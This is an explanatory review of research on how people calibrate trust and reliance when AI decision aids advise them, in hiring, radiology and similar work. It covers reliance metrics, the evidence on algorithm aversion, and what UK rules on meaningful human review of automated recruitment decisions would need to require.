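# How people calibrate trust in automated decision systems, and what this means for rules on meaningful human involvement

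## Decision aids, their users and the rule that a human must be involved

A decision aid is a system that gives a person a score, a label or a recommendation about a case they have to decide. Recruiters use decision aids to sort applications, radiologists to read X-rays, child-protection hotline staff to spot high-risk calls, and courts to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The reviewer is the person who sees the aid's output and can accept or change it before it takes effect.

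*Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a survey of experiments, explains why people and machines share decisions. In fields like criminal justice and healthcare, there are safety, ethical and legal reasons not to leave decisions to a machine, but people working without one can be slow and inaccurate. As a compromise, the machine predicts and the person decides, free to follow the prediction or ignore it. This works only if the person follows the prediction when it is right and departs from it when it is wrong, and they have to do so without knowing which it is.

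According to *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), advising is the most common role for such systems in research and in practice. In some stock-picking set-ups, though, the person and the system each propose a price, and the outcome depends on how closely they agree. Elsewhere the system decides and a person supervises it. In real workplaces, this supervised role can be hard to distinguish from advising, for example in hiring.

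### From an application to a colour

Automated recruitment tools commonly produce a suitability or "fit" score. *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of a 2026 report by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, describes how these tools produce the score. The tool collects information from written applications and skills tests. An algorithm analyses this information for features that suit the role, such as adaptability or resourcefulness, and combines the results using weights the recruiter set.

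Suppose a tool marks each candidate out of ten for adaptability and for resourcefulness, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. A candidate with marks of 7 and 4 scores 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.8. If green starts at 7 and amber at 5, the recruiter sees amber. If amber started at 6 instead, the same answers would be rated red.

Many aids learn their weights from past cases instead, but they still need a threshold to turn a number into a recommendation, and the threshold affects what people do. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Their aid averaged the estimates of eight neural networks into a likelihood for each finding, and put a red triangle beside any finding that reached 0.6. The radiologists could see both the number and the triangle, but those who had the advice from the start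 marked as present only 20% of the findings just below the threshold (0.55 to 0.59), compared with 48% of those just above it (0.60 to 0.65). The small difference in likelihood can explain little of that gap. When the researchers fitted a curve to all the answers, they estimated a jump of 24 percentage points at the threshold itself.

In a case study from the ICO, a manager sees each candidate's overall rating (red, amber or green) and a copy of their answers. She was trained to review every score, but in practice she prioritises the greens, may review some of the ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO contrasts her with a recruiter who could be using the same software but goes through all the scores, profiles and answers, also looks at CVs, and then decides on each person.

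Some employers reject candidates without any human review. The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) describes a process in which a high score may take a candidate to an interview with the hiring manager, while a score below the threshold may mean rejection before any recruiter has looked. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 human-resources and talent professionals in the UK by Zinc, a background-checking company, which found that 37% automated rejections entirely.

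### How experiments put advice in front of people

To measure how a rating affects a decision, a researcher has to know what the person would have decided without it. Psychologists already had a procedure for this, because they have studied for decades how people take advice from one another. They often use the judge-advisor system, in which an advisor gives advice and a judge (not necessarily a court judge) makes the final decision. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) points out that this closely resembles a person working with a decision aid, and researchers have adopted it almost unchanged to study decision aids.

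A trial from *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) is typical. Participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction about that person and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. Next they saw an AI system's prediction with a written explanation and, to show they had read the explanation, had to pick out the features it highlighted. They then repeated their prediction and confidence rating.

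To tell whether someone relied on a decision aid, we need to know the answer she gave before seeing its advice. Suppose a recruiter rejects a candidate whom the aid rated red. She may have followed the rating, or she may have read the candidate's answers and thought them poor. If she had written "interview" before seeing the rating, her switch to "reject" would show that the advice influenced her. If she had already written "reject", her final answer would reveal nothing about reliance, because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains, nobody can infer reliance from a case in which the first answer and the advice agree. The informative cases are those in which they disagree, where she should keep her answer if it is right and switch if the aid is right.

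The alternative is to show the case and the advice together and ask for one answer. This is how a recruiter's dashboard works, and it is also the commoner design in the wider literature. *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (2025) reviewed 105 articles published between 2013 and June 2023 and counted 131 sequences of interaction in them. Advice came from the start in 67. In 28 the person answered first, and in 25 the person had to ask the system for something, either its answer or supporting information. (Some sequences combined several patterns.)

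By contrast, experiments designed to measure whether reliance is appropriate usually ask participants to answer once before seeing the advice and again afterwards. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found 22 such studies, most of them published since 2023, and 20 used this two-step design, known as the judge-advisor set-up. Four showed the advice from the start, some alongside the two-step version. The two-step design is common because most of the studies' measures need a first answer to compare with the last.

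But asking for a first answer also changes the behaviour under study. Fogliato and colleagues compared the two set-ups. The 11 radiologists who had the advice from the start accepted 71% of the findings that the aid flagged, compared with 65% for the 8 who first had to commit to a provisional diagnosis. Those 8 revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, and changed their minds in about 5% of the cases where they had disagreed with the aid. Overall accuracy was nearly the same (91% and 90%), in part because the radiologists with advice from the start also agreed more often with flags that were wrong. The groups were small and the researchers used a looser significance threshold than usual (10%), so the exact sizes of the differences deserve little weight.

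The direction of the effect is more certain. Summing up earlier comparisons, *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports that people who answer before seeing the advice rely less on wrong advice, that people who see the advice first are faster and more confident, and that one comparison found no significant difference in accuracy. Judge-advisor experiments, in which people answer first, therefore probably make people look somewhat more independent than they would be at an office dashboard.

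### From control rooms to machine-learned advice

The field began with operators in cockpits and control rooms who watched a machine run a process. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) traces its history from the early 1980s, when interest in computer-based decision aids surged and early studies found users following advice that was clearly incorrect or irrelevant. By the late 1980s, researchers were worrying about nuclear power plants. Conversely, they were also finding that operators trusted their control systems too little, and that accidents followed.

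In 1987 Muir proposed a model of how trust between people and machines develops, to help users trust decision aids to the right degree. Researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers, then took up the subject. At the field's CHI conference in 1994, Bauhs and Cooke reported that information about an expert system helped users judge how reliable it was but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley described both too much and too little reliance on automation in an article that became a standard reference, and in 2004 Lee and See published the first conceptual model of what makes trust in automation appropriate. Interest grew steeply between 2012 and 2022, as machine learning spread. The gap Bauhs and Cooke found between belief and behaviour has persisted. Raees and Papangelis concluded in 2026 that asking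 people about their trust is a poor way to learn whether they rely on a system appropriately.

Machine learning also changed the task of judging when to trust a system. A control room operator can learn how one system behaves by watching it for hours, whereas a reviewer gets separate advice on each of many cases. Fogliato and colleagues note that the model's accuracy often varies with the type of case and can degrade over time. Lai and colleagues add that in tasks like predicting reoffending, a model may find patterns that people do not recognise. Reviewers then struggle to tell whether such a pattern is real or a coincidence in the data, a difficulty that was rare in control rooms.

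The whole literature is weak in its choice of participants. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis examined, the participants were lay people or crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, and in 7 the "AI" was simulated. Hardly any participants are recruiters. Lai and colleagues noted in 2021 that there was little research on hiring and attributed this to a shortage of datasets. The 2025 review of 105 articles shows little improvement, with 26 of its 108 decision tasks coming from healthcare and 2 from human resources.

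Hiring is also hard to study because an experimenter can call advice wrong only with an answer to check it against. For the dog X-rays, that answer was the majority view of 10 to 13 radiologists. A rejected candidate never does the job, so an employer seldom finds out that the rejection was a mistake, and the recruiter who followed the red rating gets no feedback.

### What human-centred design adds

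Human-centred design starts with the people who will use a system. Designers study them at work, build prototypes with them, test the prototypes on realistic tasks and revise. In research on decision aids, this method covers some of what a one-off online experiment leaves out.

Studies of people at work can show how trust changes with time and circumstance. *AI as Teammate or Tool?* (Samu, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviews 24 works from 2023 to 2025 and finds that most of the interface studies tested a fixed design in a single session. One exception was a set of interviews with people in logistics planning who had used an aid for a long time. Frequent updates and inconsistent behaviour had reduced their trust even where the aid still performed acceptably, an effect that a short experiment could not have detected. A policing study in the same review covered both officers and members of the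 community. Officers often relied on the system's initial outputs despite a heavy mental workload, while community members were sceptical on ethical grounds.

Most examples of building decision aids with users come from medicine. *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (2023), another review, lists a diagnosis tool designed for pathologists and a project to co-design an explainable aid for clinical decisions.

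The dog X-ray study is an example of testing with users. The participants worked for Mars, the pet healthcare company that was considering deploying the aid. Their questions were based on the assessments they make in their daily jobs, and the company might have adopted either of the set-ups tested. However, the study had only 19 radiologists, while the studies counted by Raees and Papangelis averaged about 309 participants. Evidence on reviewers therefore tends to come either from large groups doing tasks outside their own jobs or from small groups doing their usual work, and a claim is safest when both kinds of evidence support it.

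### Why the law looks at the reviewer

Some legal duties apply only when no human is meaningfully involved in a decision, so whether they apply depends more on how the reviewer works than on the software. Under UK data protection law, for example, an employer must give candidates extra safeguards if its recruiters accept the software's ratings without weighing up each application. If they do weigh up each one, the rules on automated decisions do not apply.

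Employers can easily believe, sincerely but wrongly, that a person decides on every candidate. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, which contains the red, amber and green case study, draws on conversations with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Most believed that their tools only supported decisions, but the ICO concluded that many were likely relying on solely automated decisions, at least for candidates with low scores. The employers had volunteered and the ICO did not audit them, so these findings don't show how common the problem is across the economy.

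A recruiter who opens every file may still go along with a decision aid's wrong rating. A rule that relies on her involvement to protect candidates works only if she can notice the aid's mistakes and will act on them. How well can people in her position tell right advice from wrong, and what helps or hinders them? What would the law have to require of human involvement if it followed the evidence?

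## Trust, reliance and calibration: definitions and measurement

Many researchers ask people how much they trust an aid, and many count how often people follow its advice. Neither measure shows how well people tell right advice from wrong, because a reviewer can score high on both and still follow the aid when it is wrong.

### Trust and reliance

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that much later work builds on, defines trust as an attitude. A person who trusts a system expects it to help her reach her goals, even though the outcome is uncertain and she has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, and she relies on the system in a given case if she follows its advice.

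*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference between trust and reliance with a bank adviser. A customer who does not trust the adviser may still follow the advice because it is her best option. She may also trust the adviser in general but decide that a particular piece of advice is wrong. Similarly, a recruiter with 400 applications to clear by Friday might rely on a screening tool she does not trust and reject every candidate it marks red. Her colleague might trust the same tool but interview a red candidate because he knows that it misreads foreign degrees.

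Trust influences reliance. Lee and See argue that it guides people most when a system is too complex, or a situation too unexpected, for them to understand fully. Schemmer and colleagues point out that reliance also depends on how risky the decision seems and how confident people are in their own judgement.

Researchers have not always distinguished trust from reliance. Mehrotra and colleagues describe two 1994 papers that use "trust calibration" in different senses. Bauhs and Cooke meant the relation between how much people rely on a system and how reliable it is. Lee and Moray meant the match between a person's trust and what the system can do, which is now the usual sense. Someone who relies heavily on an excellent system that she distrusts would be well calibrated in Bauhs and Cooke's sense but badly calibrated in Lee and Moray's.

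### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust in a system and the system's capability. In their terms, a person overtrusts a system when her trust exceeds its capability and distrusts it when her trust falls short.

Resolution is how closely trust follows differences in capability. Suppose a screening tool correctly assesses 95% of sales applicants but only 65% of engineering applicants. A recruiter who sees equal numbers of each expects it to be 80% accurate for both groups. Her trust is well calibrated on average, but its resolution is poor because she trusts the tool equally for both groups despite the 30-percentage-point difference in its accuracy.

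Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular time. A recruiter might trust the tool's skills-test marks but doubt its reading of CVs, which Lee and See would call high functional specificity. If her trust drops the week a faulty update arrives and recovers when the supplier fixes it, her trust also has high temporal specificity.

Researchers still describe what people do with automation using the terms Parasuraman and Riley introduced in 1997. Use is an operator's choice to switch automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, and disuse is neglecting it when it would help. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a task without regard for the people who have to work with the result. Lee and See add that misuse often happens when people unknowingly break an assumption the system depends on. For example, a recruiter might screen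 engineers with a tool built for sales jobs.

Kraus (2019) writes in *The more you know*, a paper on automated driving, that people with calibrated trust neither misuse nor disuse a system. But calibration is not enough for a reviewer who decides many separate cases, because overriding the aid helps only if she can pick out cases where it is likely to be wrong. An override is a final decision that differs from the aid's recommendation. Suppose an aid is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases and she knows this. If she accepts every recommendation, she gets 80 right. If she tries to match her reliance to the aid's reliability by overriding 20 recommendations at random, she can expect to get 68 right: 64 of the 80 she accepts and 4 of the 20 she overrides.

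Research on decision aids assesses reliance case by case. Appropriate reliance means accepting the aid's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output instead of looking for evidence oneself.

Lee and See caution that reliance is often a matter of degree. When an aid gives a number, researchers can measure the degree with the weight of advice:

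weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A caseworker who first puts a family's risk at 30%, sees a decision aid's estimate of 50% and settles on 40% has moved 10 of the 20 percentage points towards the advice, giving it a weight of 0.5. In a yes-or-no decision she can only keep her answer or switch, so researchers count how often people switch.

### Two reviewers and a hundred cases

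In a hypothetical test, a reviewer answers each of 100 yes-or-no cases once before seeing the aid's advice and once afterwards. Her first answer and the aid's advice are both right in 60 cases and both wrong in 10. Only the aid is right in 20 cases, and only she is right in the other 10. Alone, she would get 70 right and the aid 80.

Two reviewers, C and D, both start from these answers, and neither changes an answer when the aid agrees with it. They differ in how they handle the 30 disagreements.

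| Before the advice | Cases | C right at the end | D right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Only the aid right | 20 | 18 | 14 |
| Only the reviewer right | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 85 | 77 |

C and D each override the aid nine times. C keeps 7 right answers and 2 wrong ones, and so does better than the aid alone. D keeps 3 right answers and 6 wrong ones, and would have made fewer mistakes by accepting every recommendation. Anyone who looked only at their override rates would conclude that they work equally well.

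Two other common measures have the same weakness:

agreement rate = final decisions that match the advice ÷ all decisions

switching rate = switches to the aid's answer ÷ cases in which the first answer and the advice differed

The agreement rate is 91% for both reviewers. C switches in 18 + 3 = 21 of 30 disagreements and D in 14 + 7 = 21, so both also have a switching rate of 70%. These rates don't reflect whether the advice was right.

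Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of measures that do:

relative AI reliance = switches to the aid's answer ÷ cases in which the person was first wrong and the aid right

relative self-reliance = first answers kept ÷ cases in which the person was first right and the aid wrong

C has a relative AI reliance of 18/20, or 90%, and a relative self-reliance of 7/10, or 70%. D's figures are 70% and 30%.

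Both measures leave out cases in which the aid confirms the person's first answer, partly because, as explained earlier, nobody can infer reliance from them. Schemmer and colleagues also give an ethical reason. When a decision turns out wrong, it matters whether a competent person gave up a right answer because of the advice or would have been wrong without it.

The two ratios also show when a reviewer adds something to the aid. She does so if the right answers she keeps outnumber the right recommendations she rejects:

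relative self-reliance × cases only she had right > (1 − relative AI reliance) × cases only the aid had right

For C this is 0.7 × 10 = 7 against 0.1 × 20 = 2, a net gain of 5 over the aid's 80. For D it is 3 against 6, a net loss of 3. Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate only when the person and the aid together outperform both the person alone and the aid alone. C meets that standard. D improves on her own 70 but not on the aid's 80, so she falls short. (The inequality tests only the comparison with the aid. To beat her own unaided score, a reviewer must also correct more of her answers by switching than she spoils.)

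Estimating either ratio precisely takes many cases. C's relative self-reliance of 70% is based on only ten, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 40% to 89%. Schemmer and colleagues asked 199 participants to each judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and chose the reviews so that the aid was wrong about half of them. Since people were right only slightly more than half the time by themselves, a typical participant would have had about four cases for each ratio, and one different answer would have moved that ratio by 25 percentage points. Averaging over a hundred people reduces this noise, but assessing one reviewer fairly would take far more than 16 cases.

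### Better judgement or a stronger lean

A reviewer who switches to the AI's advice more often will raise her relative AI reliance and lower her relative self-reliance, without getting any better at telling good advice from bad. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports such a trade-off. Example-based explanations raised relative AI reliance by somewhere between 0.3% and 32.9% compared with explanations that highlighted features of the case. They also lowered relative self-reliance by between 1.0% and 24.6% compared with no explanation. These ranges are wide, so the sizes of the effects are uncertain. Reporting only one of the two measures would have hidden the trade-off and made the explanations look clearly helpful or clearly harmful, depending on the measure.

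Signal detection theory grew out of work on radar, whose operators had to decide whether a blip was an aircraft or noise. The theory separates how well an operator could distinguish the two (sensitivity) from how much evidence the operator wanted before reporting an aircraft (criterion). A reviewer who disagrees with an aid similarly has to decide whether the aid is right, and she switches to its answer if she thinks it is.

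Her hit rate, H, is the share of cases in which she switches when the aid is right, which is the same as relative AI reliance. Her false-alarm rate, F, is the share in which she switches when the aid is wrong, or 1 minus relative self-reliance. The formulas are:

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. Proportions of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 become −0.52, 0, 0.52 and 1.28.

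C's hit rate is 0.9 and her false-alarm rate is 0.3, which gives a sensitivity of about 1.8. D's rates are both 0.7, so her sensitivity is zero. She switches in 70% of disagreements whether the aid is right or wrong, so on average she does no better than if she switched at random.

Their criteria are −0.38 for C and −0.52 for D. A negative criterion means a lean towards switching, which is sensible here because the aid is right in 20 of the 30 disagreements. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best criterion is ln(10/20)/d′. For C, this is −0.38, the same as her actual criterion. For D, no criterion beats following the aid every time.

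If wrongly rejecting a good candidate does more harm than interviewing a weak one, a recruiter should want stronger evidence before she accepts a red rating than before she accepts a green one. The formulas assume that a reviewer's evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, and few studies have enough answers from each person to check this.

### The cost of each kind of failure

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, make a similar distinction but measure each failure by the loss it causes. They begin with a contradiction in the usual definitions. When people do worse with an aid than the aid does alone, it seems that they should have followed it more. But researchers often find that most mistakes in such experiments came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that people should have followed it less.

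D, for example, follows the aid in the wrong cases. Of her 13 avoidable mistakes, 7 came from accepting wrong advice and 6 from rejecting right advice. She seems to rely on the aid too little if judged by her score, which is lower than the aid's, and too much if judged by these mistakes, but neither description identifies the problem.

Guo and colleagues define a person's reliance level as the probability that she chooses the aid's answer when it differs from her own. This is the switching rate, which is 70% for both C and D. The researchers then compare her score with those of imaginary rational decision-makers who see the same information and choose between her first answer and the aid's.

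If the files contain enough information to settle every disagreement, someone who always chose correctly between her own answer and the aid's would get 90 of the 100 cases right, because both answers were wrong in the other 10. If she had to pick either the aid or herself for all 100 cases, she would pick the aid and get 80 right. Case-by-case judgement can therefore add at most 10 correct decisions.

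Next, imagine a perfect chooser who has to switch exactly as often as C and D do, in 21 of the 30 disagreements. She would follow the aid in all 20 cases where it is right and in one where it is wrong, and get 89. From these scores, Guo and colleagues calculate two losses, each as a share of the 10 cases that were there to be gained:

reliance loss = (90 − 89) ÷ 10 = 0.1 for both reviewers

discrimination loss = (89 − 85) ÷ 10 = 0.4 for C, and (89 − 77) ÷ 10 = 1.2 for D

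C and D each get one case wrong because they follow the aid slightly too often. C gets another 4 wrong, and D another 12, because they fail to tell right advice from wrong. If a manager noticed the wrong advice that D had accepted and told her to override more, D would probably do worse, because with her present judgement two out of every three extra overrides would reject right advice.

The assumption about the files matters a great deal. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern that people can learn to spot, from random ones. If all of an aid's errors were random, nobody could do better than always following either their own judgement or the aid, whichever was more accurate on average, and D's main fault would be that she didn't follow the aid every time. Guo and colleagues reanalysed earlier experiments, mostly assuming that a perfect chooser could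 settle every case, which gives an upper limit on what people could have achieved. They reached the same conclusions in a more cautious analysis that grouped similar cases.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with help from an aid about as accurate as they were. People with the aid did better than either could alone. The aid's explanations did not improve results further, and Bansal and colleagues suspected this was because explanations made people rely on the aid too much. Guo and colleagues found that participants had followed the aid more often than was ideal, but that this had barely reduced their performance. Most of the loss came from misjudging when to follow it, so trusting it less on every question would have recovered almost nothing.

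The method can also show that an experiment was badly suited to its question. In a 2019 study by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, and the aid was so much better at this than they were that even a perfect chooser would have done little better than someone who accepted all its advice. Lai and Tan also measured trust by how often people accepted the advice, which is a measure of reliance. In a third experiment, on predicting whether defendants would be re-arrested, participants improved on their unaided performance when they gave a probability but not when they had to answer yes or no. A yes-or-no measure may therefore miss some of what people learned from the advice.

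### What 22 studies counted

Researchers have not settled on a measure of appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis sort 22 studies by three views of the concept. Ten use the "traditional" view, which compares the advice only with the final decision. Another ten use the "appropriateness" view and the ratios that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023.

The remaining two take the "dominance" view, from a 2023 paper by Cabitza and colleagues, which is about whether an aid's influence makes decisions better or worse. It labels every combination of right and wrong first answers, advice and final decisions, and some of the labels conflict with those in other studies. For example, a person who drops a wrong answer for the aid's right one shows "beneficial over-reliance" in this scheme, while Schemmer and colleagues would count the same switch as correct reliance on the AI.

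The definition of over-reliance can change the measured rate a lot. By the traditional definition, C's rate is 65%, because she accepts wrong advice in 13 of the 20 cases where the aid is wrong, including 10 where she had made the same mistake herself. If we count only the cases in which she was first right and the aid was wrong, her rate is 3 out of 10, or 30%. Raees and Papangelis list a formula that divides the same three mistakes by all 30 disagreements, which gives 10%. A reader who compares over-reliance across studies without checking the denominators could easily think that people behaved differently when the rates were only calculated differently.

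The most common measure, used in 16 of the 22 studies, is the accuracy of the final decisions. Accuracy distinguishes C from D, but it also depends heavily on the aid, since anyone who accepts everything from a 95% accurate aid will be 95% accurate. Researchers measured over-reliance in 13 studies and under-reliance in only 8.

Even a score labelled "appropriate reliance" can rise without any improvement in judgement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised such a score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the researchers separated the cases by whether the aid was right, they found no sign that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it and answered correctly in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If an aid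 is right more often than not, a score that pools all the cases will rise whenever people follow the aid more.

This makes it harder to interpret the mixed results that Raees and Papangelis report for the conditions and interventions tested. They count 7 studies with a positive influence on appropriate reliance, 5 with a negative one and 6 with no explicit effect. The positive influences include making people think before they accept advice and offering a second opinion. The negative ones include difficult tasks and a poor first impression of the aid, while showing the aid's uncertainty is among those with no explicit effect. Some of this variation must reflect real differences between interventions, tasks and people. Some could come from the measures, because an intervention that makes people more cautious will look good in a study that measures only over-reliance and worse in one that also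 measures under-reliance.

### Why trust questionnaires fall short

Twenty of the 22 studies also asked participants to rate things such as their trust, their confidence or how useful they found the advice. Trust ratings are easy to collect. Schemmer and colleagues, for example, asked people after the task to rate their agreement with four statements, such as "I think I can trust the AI", on a seven-point scale.

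The result is one score for the whole session, whereas appropriate reliance depends on what a person does in each case. C and D could both give the aid five out of seven. Raees and Papangelis add that people may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them, including when both are wrong, and that people who distrust a system may still have to rely on it.

People's ratings of their own reliance on a system only moderately predict how often they follow its advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between the two was 0.425, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in participants' tendency to follow recommendations. Participants who reported relying on the system more also used its explanations more, while those who used the underlying evidence more tended to report relying on the system less.

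Even if a trust rating perfectly predicted agreement with an aid, it would not show whether people agreed in the right cases. In the hotel-review experiment, participants who trusted the aid more had higher relative AI reliance and lower relative self-reliance, meaning they were more likely to switch to its advice both when it was right and when it was wrong. Both relationships were statistically significant but small. In signal detection terms, greater trust was associated with a stronger bias towards the aid but not with clearly better judgement.

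Behaviour can also change while trust stays the same. When Schemmer and colleagues highlighted the words that had most influenced the aid, relative AI reliance was 39%, compared with 30% without the highlights, a difference on the border of statistical significance. Relative self-reliance hardly differed, at 69% and 72%. Average trust was 4.40 with the highlights and 4.45 without them, so questionnaires alone would not have shown the difference in AI reliance.

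The better measures are much harder to obtain outside a laboratory, because a hiring dashboard normally records neither a first answer nor the correct one. Schemmer and colleagues suggest estimating the missing first answers with a model trained on cases people solved without advice, although they accept that this would only approximate real behaviour. An employer with an ordinary log of recommendations and final decisions can calculate the override and agreement rates, which are the same for C and D.

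## How trust forms and how it changes after errors

Trust changes with experience, so a reviewer's override rate in her first week with an aid may be a poor guide to how she will use it a year later. Hoff and Bashir's 2015 model, summarised in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026), divides trust in automation into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation. Zhang et al., who studied automated vehicles, list culture, age and gender among the influences on it. Situational trust varies with circumstances such as time pressure and the risk of the task. Learned trust comes from knowledge of the system itself, at first from its reputation and later from its performance.

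Two recruiters who start using the same screening tool may treat its first red rating quite differently, even if they know equally little about its accuracy. One may have always disliked software that judges people, while the other may be facing a deadline. Their trust can become calibrated only if they learn how often the tool is right, so learned trust is the most important layer here.

### Before the first case

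People often expect too much of a system they have never seen at work. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict where US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers, and told them that a statistical model could do the same. Participants who had seen no forecasts expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and thought they would place 17 themselves. The model actually placed about 6 correctly, and the participants about 2.

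Information about accuracy can change this initial trust. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment in which participants who knew a combat identification aid's reliability trusted and relied on it more than those who did not. In medicine, Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) found that people clearly preferred an AI provider to a human one when they knew that the AI had performed better. Their paper, *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, re-examined data from Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), who had claimed that people always prefer a human provider. Pezzo and Beckstead found that this was true only when the two had equally good track records.

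*In Praise of Computation* (2025) reports that people divided about equally when they had to choose between a human and an algorithm in a range of settings. Many moved towards the algorithm after learning something about it, but many others did not.

### The first few cases

A supplier measures a tool's accuracy on its own test cases, which may differ from a recruiter's applicants. In 2019 Yin and colleagues studied how people respond to a model's stated accuracy and to the accuracy they then observe in practice. Both affected how much people trusted the model and how often they followed it, and the effect of the stated accuracy depended on the accuracy they observed.

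Early observations can mislead, however, because a handful of cases is weak evidence. An aid that is right 90% of the time will, on average, get 18 of its first 20 cases right. An aid that is right 80% of the time has about a one in five chance of doing at least that well, so a mediocre tool could at first look to a recruiter as accurate as a good one.

The timing of errors also affects trust. In 2020 Nourani and colleagues kept the accuracy of an image classifier constant and varied only whether people saw its errors early or late. People who knew the subject well formed a bad first impression if they saw errors early, and they trusted the system less for the rest of the session. If they saw correct answers first, they adjusted their trust as they went along. Novices relied on the system too much because they knew too little to notice its errors. This suggests that reviewers learn from watching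 a system perform only if they can recognize its errors.

### Trust compared with self-confidence

A reviewer who has judged the aid correctly still has to decide whether it is better than she is. In 1994, Lee and Moray had people run a simulated plant that they could control by hand or leave to automation. In general, people used the automation when they trusted it more than their own control, and took over when they trusted themselves more.

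A person can therefore rely on an aid in the wrong cases even when they judge the aid accurately. In the earlier example, a tool is far better at assessing sales applicants than engineers. A recruiter who finds sales applicants easy to judge may override the tool on them but defer to it on engineers, because she feels unsure how to judge them.

Dietvorst and colleagues collected the best-known evidence on how people respond to seeing an algorithm fail. They found that people tend to avoid an algorithm, especially after seeing it err, even when it outperforms humans, and they named this tendency algorithm aversion. In the first of their five experiments, 361 participants acted as university admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done compared with their classmates, using information such as test scores and interview quality.

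The researchers divided the participants into four groups. The first watched a statistical model make 15 predictions and saw the true result after each. The second made 15 predictions themselves and saw the results, the third did both, and the fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own predictions or the model's for ten new students. They earned a dollar for each prediction within 5 percentiles of the truth.

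The model predicted more accurately than people in all five experiments. People's average errors were 15–29% larger than the model's when they predicted students' success, and 90–97% larger in the airline task. But in all four experiments that made the comparison, people who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Of those who saw both sets of predictions, 83% had watched the model outperform the human. When the analysis included only these people, the effect remained in three experiments but was no longer statistically significant in the fourth.

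Seeing the model make errors reduced confidence in it in all four experiments, while seeing the human make larger errors significantly reduced confidence in the human in only one.

Participants' estimates suggest that watching the model make mistakes made their trust in it more accurate, rather than causing them to overreact. In the first experiment, participants who had seen no predictions thought the model would come within 5 percentiles for 47% of students, while those who had watched only the model estimated 28%. The true figure was about 18%, since the model would have earned an average of $1.78 from ten predictions, at $1 for each one that close. The group that had watched only the model also thought their own predictions would come within 5 percentiles 33% of the time, when the true figure for participants was about 14%. They still made the worse choice because they overestimated themselves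 by more than they overestimated the model.

Dietvorst and colleagues also found that most people chose the model only if they were more confident in it than in the human, and that most chose the human when they were equally confident in both. Self-confidence could also affect the choice even when confidence in the model stayed the same. In the second experiment, the researchers made success easier for some participants by paying them for any prediction within 20 percentiles of the correct answer. These participants were about as confident in the model as people under two stricter payment rules, but they were more confident in themselves (3.20 against 2.67 on a five-point scale) and less likely to choose the model.

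### Why other experiments found the opposite

Four years later, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported that people follow advice more when they think it comes from an algorithm. In their judge-advisor experiments, everyone received the same advice, and only the label differed: some participants read that it came from other people and some that it came from an algorithm. (Both labels were truthful, because the advice was an average of many people's answers.)

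In one experiment, 202 participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph. The weight of advice, or how far people moved towards it, averaged 0.45 when the advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm and 0.30 when it was labelled as human. The figures were 0.37 and 0.21 for predictions of how songs would rank in the charts, and 0.38 and 0.26 for predictions of how attractive one person would find another. The researchers also asked 119 academics, recruited mainly through a mailing list for decision researchers, to predict the results of the attraction experiment. On average, the academics expected people to favour the human advice.

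Whether participants saw the algorithm make errors explains part of the conflict. None of the participants in these experiments saw how accurate the algorithm was. Logg and colleagues point out that in the 2015 experiments, too, people who had not seen any performance either preferred the model or had no clear preference. The two sets of results therefore conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Later researchers went beyond the evidence when they cited the 2015 paper as proof that people distrust algorithms in general.

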